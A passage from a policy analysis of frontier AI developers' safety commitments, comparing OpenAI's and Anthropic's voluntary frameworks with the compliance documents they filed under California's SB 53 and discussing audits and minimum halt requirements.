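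Still, one pair of documents isn't enough to show that enforceable laws make companies promise less. OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework before SB 53 existed and hasn't withdrawn its halt clause. It also slowed some work on Astra after publishing the weaker document, so the voluntary promise had some effect. The timing doesn't show that the Codex complaint influenced the new text, because OpenAI needed a document for the EU code anyway.

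Anthropic's history is mixed evidence too. In December 2025 it published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, as OpenAI later did with its own commitments. But Anthropic's promise to pause was in the voluntary policy, so fear of California's attorney general is a poor explanation for why the company dropped the promise in February, and competition is a better one.

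The voluntary documents carry some legal risk, because SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks. If OpenAI falsely told the public that it had halted a Critical model under the Preparedness Framework, it might face a penalty for the statement, even though the promise itself was voluntary.

Audits could help, since none of OpenAI's four embedded assessors is assigned to check whether the company follows its own framework. But an audit could find that OpenAI fully complies with the Frontier Governance Framework even if the company never halts anything. Lawmakers could avoid this by setting a few minimum requirements, such as a halt at a defined level of danger. They could also require a company to use its strictest published framework as its legal one, though the company might then publish only a weaker one.

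As of early December, OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework that Axios reported in August. If the new version keeps the halt clause and specifies the safeguards a Critical model needs, that would be good evidence that OpenAI hasn't settled for the legal minimum.
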